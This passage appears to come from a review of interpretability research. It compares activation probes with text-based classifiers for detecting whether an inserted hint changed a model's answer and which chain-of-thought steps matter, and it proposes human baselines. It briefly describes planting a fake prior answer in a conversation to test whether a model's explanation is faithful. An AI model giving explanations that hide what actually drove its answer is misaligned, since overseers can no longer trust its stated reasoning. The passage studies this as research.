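The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano had only instructions. The labels show only whether the hint changed the answer, not how. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the model was unsure, since an unsure model is more likely to switch answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not determine which features their probes used.

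In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They removed steps one at a time, starting with those that seemed to influence later steps least, and left a step out if the model could still reach the right answer without it. They labelled the remaining steps as important. Probes identified important steps at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, reached no more than 60% from the text.

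The probes also did better than classifiers trained on the text with the same labels, a fairer comparison than the one with GPT-5-nano. The activations came from before the later steps existed, so the model's states contained some sign of which steps would matter.

The labels are less reliable, because which steps count as important depends partly on the order in which steps are removed. Averaged over five models and two datasets, the procedure left about 25% of the steps, while removing steps in random order left about 28%, so there must often be several different sets of steps that are enough for the answer. The researchers chose the procedure's order using measurements from inside the model, which could have made the labels easier to predict from activations, so they repeated the probing with other labels to check.

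Behavioural labels avoid the main weakness of e-SNLI as a training target because they depend on what the model does. For the same reason, they can't show whether a model reasons like a person. Neither probing study included a human comparison, although one could be added to each.

In their most effective hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin inserted an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. Camburu and colleagues similarly gave e-SNLI's workers the label and asked them to explain it. Researchers could give people the same questions and hints that models get and check whether the hints change people's and models' answers on the same items. They could also ask people which steps of a solution they don't need, and compare their choices with the steps a model needs.
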